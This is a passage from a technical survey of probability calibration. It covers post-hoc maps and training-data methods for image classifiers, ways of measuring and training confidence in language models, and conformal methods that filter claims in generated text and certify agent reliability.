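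Temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 8% to 10% in each of the nine image tests. When most of the loss comes from very confident mistakes, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/T, where T is the temperature, so a temperature of 1.1 would lower it by about 9%. The fitted temperatures were therefore probably all close to 1.1, and this uniformity suggests that the search for T stopped too early. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes the ideal temperature.

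Chidambaram and Ge also trained their networks in an unusual way, without weight decay or ordinary data augmentation, so that they would fit every label. On CIFAR-10 these networks had an ECE of 0.23 even with no labels switched. The ResNet of Thulasidasan and colleagues, which had weight decay, started at 0.023.

### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues recommend minimising refinement error first and calibrating afterwards. This advice is also relevant to the choice of training data.

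Suppose model A has a log loss of 0.50, made up of a refinement error of 0.40 and a calibration error of 0.10. Model B has a log loss of 0.46, made up of a refinement error of 0.44 and a calibration error of 0.02. A perfect post-hoc calibration map would remove the calibration error from both, leaving A at 0.40 and B at 0.44, even though B started with the lower total loss and calibration error. By this reasoning, a developer should use mixup or augmentation if it lowers the refinement error, and ignore its effect on ECE before post-hoc calibration.

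The argument assumes a good map is available. If the map removes less than half of each model's calibration error, B stays ahead. A map can fall short because its formula has the wrong shape, there are too few calibration examples, or the cases in use differ from those examples. Asare's temperatures failed for the last reason.

The theorem of Chidambaram and Ge is consistent with this argument because it covers only temperature scaling, while Berta and colleagues compare models by what the best possible calibration map could achieve. In the husky example, matrix scaling could learn from the calibration set that half of the pictures labelled "husky" are wolves, and move half of the probability to "wolf". That would remove the whole gap of 2.3, so the entire gap was calibration error.

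The result changes if only some huskies look like wolves. A network that has memorised its labels may give ambiguous and unmistakable huskies the same output, and then no calibration map can assign them different probabilities. This part of the error is refinement error, and reducing it requires a different model, perhaps one trained with mixup. The stopping rule of Berta and colleagues might also help, because it would end training before memorisation increased the refinement error.

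How often practical calibration maps are good enough remains an open question. With 1,000 classes, a user with a few thousand labels has far too few for matrix scaling and may have little choice but to use temperature scaling. In that case, better training data could prevent some of the miscalibration that a richer map would correct if more labels were available.

### What carries over to a new model

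When a company replaces its model, both approaches let it keep its data and require it to repeat some work:

| Method | What the company can keep | What it must repeat | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling or another map | The labelled calibration set | Scoring the set and fitting the map | Model outputs |
| Label smoothing | The value of ε, as a first guess | Training | Training data and weights |
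| Mixup | The value of α, as a first guess | Training, perhaps with several values of α | Training data and weights |
| Label-preserving augmentation | The altered images or the code that makes them | Training | Training data and weights |
| Rebalancing | The rebalanced dataset and the fraction b | Training | Training data and weights, but only outputs for the correction |

Mixup and label smoothing settings, like a temperature fitted to an old model, may not suit a new one. Any network can train on blended images, but an α that suited an overconfident network may be wrong for its successor. The networks that Maroñas and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet were well calibrated without mixup but had calibration errors of 0.14 to 0.18 with it. Changes to the training data also offer no general guarantee of calibration that could carry over to a new model.

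The correction for rebalancing is an exception, because the shift of ln b depends on how the company sampled its data rather than on the model. If the new model trains on the same rebalanced data, the old shift still applies, though it won't correct the new model's own errors. If a supplier trained the model and does not disclose b, the company can estimate the shift by fitting Platt scaling on a calibration set.

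Retraining a model takes much longer than recalibrating it, even when the training set is small. In Asare's study, fine-tuning MedSigLIP-448 on 4,523 images took 27 passes at about 126 seconds each, or 57 minutes on a data-centre graphics card. At 21 milliseconds per image, scoring the 1,093 validation images for a new temperature takes about 23 seconds. If the company is going to train the model anyway, mixup adds very little time to the run, but trying five values of α takes five runs.

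Mixup and label smoothing do not need a calibration set, so the company could train on the labelled examples it would otherwise have set aside for one. But it would still need some labelled examples to check whether the trained model was calibrated, and it could also use those to fit a temperature.

Changes to the training data have an advantage if the company needs a model that separates cases better. The mild form of mixup raised accuracy by about one percentage point in tests by Thulasidasan and colleagues. They also measured how well a network's confidence distinguished pictures of familiar classes from pictures of unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. Ordinary training scored 80.6, mixup 83.3, and ordinary training with temperature scaling only 56.2. When the unfamiliar pictures were random noise, the scores were 73.3, 95.9 and 54.2, in the same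 order. Temperature scaling could not have changed these scores if there had been only two classes, because it would have kept the pictures in the same order of confidence. With the ten classes used here, it can change that order, and in this single experiment with one network the change made separation much worse.

A company that rents its model cannot make these changes itself, but its supplier's changes still affect it. If the supplier starts to use label smoothing, the new version may be underconfident even though the old one was overconfident. A customer who keeps the temperature fitted to the old version will then make the new probabilities worse.

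## Experiments on the confidence of language models

Most language models are overconfident in their answers, but some are underconfident. The size and direction of the error depend on the model, the questions and how the user obtains the confidence. A post-hoc correction can remove much of the average error if the user refits it for each model. Training a model to report its confidence can also help it separate right answers from wrong ones, but training requires access to the weights.

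### Four ways to get a confidence score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D work like the outputs of an ordinary classifier. A longer answer has one probability per token, and a common confidence score is their geometric mean. For token probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90, the product is 0.62 and the geometric mean is 0.89. Neither number is the probability that the answer is right, partly because the model splits probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

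The second score, P(True), is the probability of the token "true" when the user asks the model, in a separate question, whether a proposed answer is correct. The third is a confidence written in the model's reply, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "very high" that the user converts into a number. For the fourth, agreement, the user samples many answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the share in the largest group. If 35 of 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 0.70.

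Stated confidence and agreement still work when a provider returns only text. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 or from DeepSeek's models. They also point out that token probabilities can be a poor guide even when they are available, because once a model has reasoned in writing and concluded that the answer is C, the next token is almost certain to be C, whether or not C is right.

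To fit a calibration map, the user grades a few hundred answers as right or wrong and treats the grades as a two-class problem:

| Score | Works with text only? | Suitable maps |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | No | Temperature scaling for multiple choice, Platt scaling or isotonic regression for free text |
| P(True) | No | Platt scaling or isotonic regression |
| Stated confidence | Yes | Share of right answers at each stated value, or isotonic regression |
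| Agreement | Yes, but needs many samples | Share of right answers at each level, or isotonic regression |

Language models' stated confidences tend to be round numbers. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidences from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of 5%. Each common value can therefore serve as its own bin. Platt scaling on logits requires adjusting confidences of 0% and 100% first, because their logits are infinite.

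*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared three of the scores, without correction, on 36 combinations of model and dataset. All nine models were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one, so an AUROC of 0.5 means the score doesn't separate the two.

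| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (geometric mean) | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Agreement was best on both measures but required 100 extra answers per question. An increasing calibration map could lower the ECE of the two scores that needed fewer answers, but would hardly change their AUROC.

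### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why agreement among the model's answers should still match its accuracy.

Suppose that on many questions 70% of a base model's answers agree, but the most common answer is right on only 60% of these questions. The model could reduce its log loss by making every wording of that answer slightly less likely, so that together they have a probability of 60%. The average loss would fall by

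0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023.

Training a base model minimises the loss on whole texts, which is the sum of the losses on their tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that agreement is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

The adjustment has to start with the first token, so it is easy only if the model can predict at that point how likely it is to end up with each answer. A model can plausibly do this for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a maths problem it solves step by step, because the answer depends on working it has not yet written. The theory therefore predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly, but gives no reason to expect it after step-by-step reasoning, or after reinforcement learning,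 which rewards preferred or correct answers instead of minimising log loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on two maths datasets and two sets of factual questions, sampling 50 answers per question. The models came from four families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error was unrelated to accuracy.

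Many of the models with further training were overconfident. Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps to isolate the cause. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained to minimise log loss, were better calibrated than a version with additional training on preferences between answers.

The theory may also explain why image classifiers vary so much more. Developers of base language models usually stop training before the loss on new text starts to rise, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues had seen log loss rise during such training while errors fell.

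### Underconfidence after reasoning

Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about maths. On grade-school problems, the most common of a model's 50 answers was almost always right, even when its share was well below 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict each model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated, as the theory implies.

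Part of the underconfidence comes from how the experiment defines a model's answer. If 70% of the sampled answers to a question are the same and that answer is right, the majority answer is right, but a single answer drawn at random is right only 70% of the time. A confidence of 0.70 is therefore too low for the majority answer but correct for a single answer. When Zollo and colleagues graded single answers, agreement had an ECE of only 0.037 on maths, though they tested different models. A user should therefore fit the calibration map to the kind of answer the system will deliver, whether one sample or a majority vote.

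### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or from the model. They used the probabilities of all four options on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table shows averages for six open models:

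| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training made the models more accurate but more than tripled the ECE, and the chat format added a little more.

The researchers then asked the models how likely a given answer was to be correct, placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. In the MMLU test, the researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn, so most of these answers were not ones the model would have chosen. But the gap also appeared on open-ended questions.

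A user can reduce a model's overconfidence by starting a new request and presenting the model's answer as the user's. This takes one extra call and works with text-only access, but some overconfidence remains. The confidences for the four options should add up to 100%, but their average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

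A calibration map therefore applies only to the prompt and the kind of score it was fitted with. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.10 for token probabilities, 0.04 for P(True) and 0.52 for stated percentages, so even a base model can be badly calibrated when it gives its confidence as a percentage.

### Hard questions and easy ones

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested stated confidence in 11 models on six question sets. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test and on spotting invented answers. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

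The LifeEval test varies only the difficulty of the question. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. The models' confidence rose with the true probability, but not by enough. For a margin of 1 year, they stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%.

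A map fitted to a balanced mix of questions can thus become wrong if users start asking harder ones, even though the model is the same. The error also differs between models, as these LifeEval averages show:

| Model | Stated confidence | True probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 |
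| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.040 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 |

Suppose a company corrects Claude Haiku 3's confidence scores by subtracting 27 points and then switches to Claude Sonnet 4. If the company keeps the correction, it will report an average confidence of 23% for guesses that are right 54% of the time.

On LifeEval, the stated confidence of models with built-in reasoning had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for models without it.

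### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. (Three of the 15 are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort.) The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

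| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions, and its overall error was much larger than that of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer model can therefore be worse calibrated than the one it replaces.

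Flash-Lite's stated confidence also had little relation to whether its answers were right. A recalibration map that replaced every confidence value with 55%, the model's overall accuracy, would lower its Brier score from 0.367 to about 0.247. The remaining score would be entirely refinement error and still more than twice Claude Opus 4.6's total Brier score.

More reasoning effort broadly helped GPT-5, whose Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The difference between standard and high effort is within the variation between runs. The benchmark has only 50 questions of each type, all written by one author, so it is better for detecting large errors than for ranking similar models. Anthropic and Google have since released successors to the two leading models, and these results do not show which way the newer models err.

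### Intervals that miss the truth

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for intervals instead of the probability of a single answer. They wrote 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans with very high conscientiousness scores. The questions came from data on personality, US health, health in different countries, and jobs, with 100 from each. Eleven models each gave an estimate and a 95% interval. Nine did so at up to three levels of reasoning effort, and the other two had no reasoning setting.

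The intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort level. Larger models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models also underestimated the rates of common health conditions. In the US health data, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

Extra reasoning had no consistent benefit. Across the nine models, higher effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates, but neither coverage nor accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5.2's median error did fall, from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium effort. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model appeared to do better at low effort, but mainly because they answered fewer and easier questions. In a small separate test, web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini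 3 Pro by 77%, while GPT-5.2's error fell, though not significantly.

Hobor and colleagues then applied conformal prediction separately to each combination of model, effort level and dataset. They used 30% of the valid answers for calibration and the rest for testing. The score was a normalised residual, here the error divided by the full width of the model's interval. For example, with a threshold of q = 3, an estimate of 20% with an interval of 18% to 22% gets a new interval of 8% to 32%.

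Coverage came close to 95% for most combinations. The threshold q was typically between 2 and 5. Because q applies to each side, the new intervals were 4 to 10 times as wide as the old ones, not 2 to 5 times as the paper describes. They may be too wide to be useful for many decisions.

The calibration groups were also small. Each dataset had 100 questions, so a group had at most 30 calibration answers. With 30 answers, the threshold for a 95% target is the largest score, so a single bad estimate can set the width of every interval. One in 20 calibration sets of this size gives a true coverage below about 90%. Hobor and colleagues flagged groups with fewer than 15 answers, but a 95% target needs at least 19. DeepSeek's reasoning model gave valid answers to only 11% of the questions at low effort, which left about three calibration answers per dataset.

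The experiment refitted the threshold every time, so it did not test old thresholds on new models. The thresholds ranged from 2 to 5, which suggests that reusing an old one would be risky. If a model needed a threshold of 5, a threshold of 2 would make its intervals less than half as wide as they should be.

### Refitting without grading new answers

Zollo and colleagues measure whether a new model's answers agree with each other, so that they don't have to grade them for correctness. For each calibration question, the model writes two answers, and a program records whether they match. Isotonic regression then uses the first answer's score to predict the probability of a match. If 35 of 50 answers with a score near 0.90 match their second answer, the regression maps 0.90 to about 0.70. After calibration, the model writes only one answer to each question.

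This method used 400 ungraded questions per dataset and lowered the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, while AUROC barely changed. A text-only version, which learns a score from another model's numerical representation of the question and answer, reached an ECE of 0.083. A map fitted to graded answers did better, with an ECE of 0.051.

Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibration error shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows, if new questions come from the same source. The proof covers any fixed score, including a stated confidence, but it concerns agreement rather than correctness, so a model that keeps repeating the same wrong answer will still appear confident. The map can also make calibration worse on new kinds of questions. When they transferred it between two maths datasets, its average ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected token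 probabilities.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers who control a model's weights can train it to be calibrated. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, a confident wrong answer gets the same reward as a hesitant wrong answer.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ask the model for one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward is

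correctness + [1 − (first confidence − success rate)²] + [1 − (second confidence − correctness)²].

The target for the first confidence is the success rate, which is the share of sampled answers to the question that are right. The target for the second is 1 if the particular answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 5 of 8 answers are right, the first target is 0.625, and the second is 1 for each of those 5 answers and 0 for the other 3.

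They compared this with training on correctness alone, using maths problems and models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The table evaluates the confidence stated after the answer:

| Model and reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.210 |
| 7B, CALIBER | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 |
| 30B, correctness only | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.166 |
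| 30B, CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 |

A post-hoc map could not have matched CALIBER's Brier score of 0.130. The stated confidence of the 7B model trained on correctness alone contained almost no information about which answers were right, so the best map would have returned about 79% for every answer. That would have lowered the model's Brier score only to about 0.166.

Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which version of each trained model to report and to evaluate it, so the maths results are probably slightly too favourable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that was not used in this choice, CALIBER still lowered the 30B model's ECE from 0.400 to 0.025. It was much less successful on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The 30B model got only 5% of these right, and its ECE was 0.399, so its average stated confidence was still about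 45%.

Reinforcement learning can learn only from confidences that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The paper also proves that how often a model states a value limits the training signal for that value, so a model that almost always states 95% learns very slowly to state 30%. In one training run, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, because the model only shifted between a few common values.

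Their remedy is to fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning, on examples spread evenly over the range of confidences. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the answer's correctness, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. This improved calibration and separation for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

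### Training agreement, and a fitted alternative

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the agreement among a model's sampled answers instead of a confidence number the model states. On top of the reward for correctness, a right answer gets an extra reward for agreeing with the other samples, and a wrong answer gets one for disagreeing with them. This training makes agreement better evidence of correctness. If three of eight answers share the same mistake, each of them disagrees with five of the other seven and gets 5/7 of the extra reward. If the three mistakes are all different, each gets the full amount.

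Yu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one question-answering dataset and tested them on that dataset and three others. They also fitted a classifier, a post-hoc method, that predicts correctness from the word overlap among a model's answers. Here are the four-dataset averages, with ECE first and AUROC second:

| Model | Untrained, agreement-based score | Trained, agreement-based score | Untrained, fitted classifier | Trained, fitted classifier |
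|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.747 | 0.108, 0.834 | 0.029, 0.750 | 0.031, 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259, 0.788 | 0.111, 0.868 | 0.115, 0.699 | 0.061, 0.816 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.743 | 0.130, 0.805 | 0.039, 0.656 | 0.028, 0.713 |

For Llama and Mistral, fitting the classifier on the untrained model gave a much lower ECE than training the model did, and for Qwen the two were about equal. Training gave a clearly higher AUROC for all three. A developer who mainly needs accurate percentages could therefore fit the classifier without training the model, while one who needs to find wrong answers would gain more from training. Using both gave a lower ECE than training alone for every model, but somewhat reduced AUROC.

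When the model changes, repeating the training takes far more work than refitting a map. One pass of Yu and colleagues' method over 10,000 questions, with eight answers to each, requires generating 80,000 answers and judging which ones agree. Finlay and colleagues trained each of their two models separately for 500 steps. Refitting a map takes a few hundred graded answers, or about 800 ungraded ones with Zollo and colleagues' method.

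## Conformal methods for free text and AI agents

A prediction set for a photograph is a list of classes, but a request such as "Write a short biography of this chemist" has no list of possible answers. Researchers instead either remove doubtful claims from a response until the rest is correct with a chosen probability, or sample several answers and build a set from them. Both methods have a coverage guarantee that applies to any model, but it can hold even when the responses are too short or vague to be useful.

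### Why ordinary prediction sets do not work for text

The usual procedure scores every possible answer and keeps those with scores at or below a threshold. This is practical for classification, where a computer can score 1,000 classes, and for regression, where the resulting set of numbers can usually be written as an interval. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same rule also defines a set of texts, but that nobody could list its members or describe it in a usable way. A language model also typically gives the user one sampled answer at a time, not a probability for every possible answer.

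*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids listing possible responses by treating each response as the set of all statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes the full truth, "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky". A response is correct exactly when its set contains the truth. Removing details from a response enlarges its set and makes it more likely to contain the truth, just as adding classes to a prediction set does.

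### Filtering the claims in a response

The method has five steps:

1. A language model splits each of n calibration responses into separate claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a score, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be correct. One option is to count how many of five other responses to the same prompt contain the claim.
3. Someone labels every claim as correct or false.
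4. For each response, the user finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim, where a threshold removes all claims with that score or a lower one.
5. The k-th smallest of these n thresholds, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as before, becomes the threshold for new responses.

Suppose a calibration response about a chemist contains five claims:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | 0.98 | Yes |
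| She was born in Lyon | 0.90 | Yes |
| She studied in Geneva | 0.75 | No |
| She taught for 20 years | 0.60 | Yes |
| She won a national prize in 1951 | 0.35 | No |

This response needs a threshold of 0.75, which removes both false claims and one correct one. With 99 labelled responses and a 90% target, the final threshold is the 90th smallest of the thresholds those responses need. If that is 0.92, a new response with the same five scores keeps only "She was a chemist". The filter also removes her birthplace, because responses with more confident errors raised the threshold.

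The proof uses the same rank argument. The new response's lowest safe threshold is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so there is a 90% chance that everything the filter keeps is correct. This probability applies to whole responses, so a response with one false claim among 20 counts as a failure.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. It raised the share of biographies with no false claims from 25–30% to about 80% by removing about half of the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share of correct responses by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing about 10% of the claims. For these figures, they set each threshold on 49 responses and applied it to the remaining one. In a separate check, they repeatedly split the 50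 responses in half at random and set the threshold on one half. The share of correct responses in the other half was close to the target on average, with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

### What the filter leaves

In one example, GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his party, campaigns and historical work. Filtering left only his birth and death dates and the statement that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia. Heavier filtering can remove everything, and an empty response counts as correct under the guarantee. If the filter empties 40% of responses, it meets a 90% target even when only about 83% of the remaining responses are correct.

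In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems that give the model reference documents along with the question. They measured how often any text remained after filtering and whether it was enough to answer the question. When they set a high target for correctness, the filtered responses were often empty or uninformative. Filtering also cannot add a fact that the model left out.

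The losses can be worse when claims depend on each other. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that Mohri and Hashimoto check the truth of each claim independently. A filtered solution to a maths problem can therefore contain only correct steps but lack the one that connects them.

A better score reduces these losses without weakening the guarantee. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) fitted a combination of four scores on medical questions. With a 90% target, the filter kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% when it used the score based on repeated responses.

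### Adapting the guarantee to the prompt

Even with the better score, the filter removed most of the text, so Cherian and colleagues also let the probability of correctness vary between prompts. They use part of the labelled data to learn, for each kind of prompt, the highest probability at which the filter would still keep at least 70% of the claims. They then calibrate the thresholds on the rest, using the quantile regression that Gibbs and colleagues developed for overlapping groups.

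In one example, GPT-3.5 answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee that the response contained no false claims required removing nearly all of it. The adaptive method kept almost all of it and gave a 63% probability that what remained contained no false claims. A reader may still find 63% too low for medical advice, but can see the risk. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. The theorem guarantees that these probabilities are accurate for bands of probability and groups of prompts chosen in advance. For example, responses with a stated probability of 70% to 80% are correct 70% to 80% of the time.

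Adapting the threshold also makes error rates more even across subjects. In tests on Wikipedia biographies, the filter's error rate with a single threshold depended on how many views the person's page received. The adaptive threshold kept the error rate close to the target at every level of popularity by removing more claims about obscure people. The scores were less informative on biographies than on medical questions, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography.

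### Sets of sampled answers

For questions with short answers, a user can sample several answers from the model, group those with the same meaning and return the most plausible groups as a set. This fails when none of the sampled answers is right. If that happens for 30% of questions, no choice among the samples can reach 90% coverage.

Noorani and colleagues add a catch-all label, "everything else", which stands for all the answers that the model did not produce. A set that includes it always covers the truth but tells the user little, so their method tries to use it rarely. It relies on an estimate of the missing mass, the probability that a further sample would be an answer not yet seen. The classical Good–Turing estimate of this is

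missing mass ≈ (answers seen exactly once) ÷ (number of samples).

Suppose six of ten samples give answer A, two give B, and C and D appear once each. The estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%. Noorani and colleagues similarly estimate how much one more sample would reduce it, as twice the number of answers seen exactly twice, divided by the square of the number of samples. Here that is 2 × 1/100, or 2 percentage points. The method keeps sampling while the expected reduction is large enough, so it takes more samples on questions where they help.

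A sampled answer's score is one minus its estimated probability, and the catch-all's score is two minus the missing mass. The catch-all therefore scores at least as high as any sampled answer. The usual calibration then sets the threshold. If the threshold is 1.7, the catch-all enters the set whenever the estimated missing mass is 30% or more.

The table compares the method with two earlier ones, Conformal Language Modeling (CLM) and SCOPE-Gen, to which Noorani and colleagues added the same label. All three used the same average number of samples. The last three columns show the share of sets that contained the catch-all:

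| Task | Coverage target | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | Missing-mass method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying shapes from drawing code | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Grade-school maths | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

On the maths problems, the new method's coverage was 95%: 79% from ordinary sets of sampled answers that contained the right one, and 16% from sets with the catch-all label. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) notes that this label enlarges the set of permitted outputs but does not make the model produce correct answers more often.

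The Good–Turing estimate also depends only on the model's answers, not on whether they are correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its estimated missing mass is zero. Calibration preserves coverage, but it can make the sets less informative. If this happened on more than 10% of the calibration questions, a 90% target would raise the threshold to 2 and put the catch-all in every set.

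### A reliability level for AI agents

Charafeddine Mouzouni's *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* uses sampled answers to decide whether a system is good enough to deploy. The system answers each of n calibration questions ten times, and a program groups matching answers and ranks the groups by size. A person, or a program with an answer key, then checks whether the most common answer is right. The reliability level is

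(questions whose most common answer is right) ÷ (n + 1).

If the most common answer is right on 90 of 99 questions, the level is 90%. Mouzouni suggests that 50 to 100 quick checks are enough. These are results for five models on academic multiple-choice questions (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), in order of their MMLU level:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
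|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 94.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.6% | 96.0% | – |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77.8% | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.7% | 95.4% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 89.8% | – |

GPT-4.1 also scored 75.4% on film recommendations and 69.9% on programming problems.

Mouzouni calls the reliability level a lower bound on how often the most common answer will be right, but this does not follow from the conformal theorem. The theorem requires the user to choose the target before seeing the scores, while the reliability level is calculated from them. The level is effectively the accuracy on the calibration questions, reduced very slightly. If a system's true accuracy is 85%, more than a third of 50-question calibration sets will give a level above that. To get a real lower bound, a user would need to subtract a margin for sampling error.

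Mouzouni also built prediction sets from the most common answers, with a fixed coverage target of 90%. For GPT-4.1, coverage was 95.6% on GSM8K and 97.6% on TruthfulQA, but only 83.8% on MMLU, 79.2% on film recommendations and 70.7% on programming. (Other tables in the paper put the MMLU figure at about 98%.) On those three benchmarks, the model gave no correct answer in 20 attempts for 15% to 27% of the questions. The theory requires an infinite threshold in such cases, so the guarantee did not apply to the finite sets that the experiments returned. Adding a catch-all label would have restored coverage, but the sets would still have lacked the correct answers to those questions.

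Despite the paper's title, all the tests used single questions. An agent that takes many steps and uses tools can fail in ways these tests do not measure.

A reliability level also applies only to one version of a system with one set of settings. If a company replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 nano and kept the old certificate for MMLU, it would overstate the system's reliability by 17 points. Models with similar levels on one task can have different levels on another. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small are within two points of each other on GSM8K and TruthfulQA but 11 points apart on MMLU. Mouzouni describes periodic recalibration as the standard remedy when a system is updated. A company with an answer key can automate this by running the new version on the same questions.

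### Who decides what is correct

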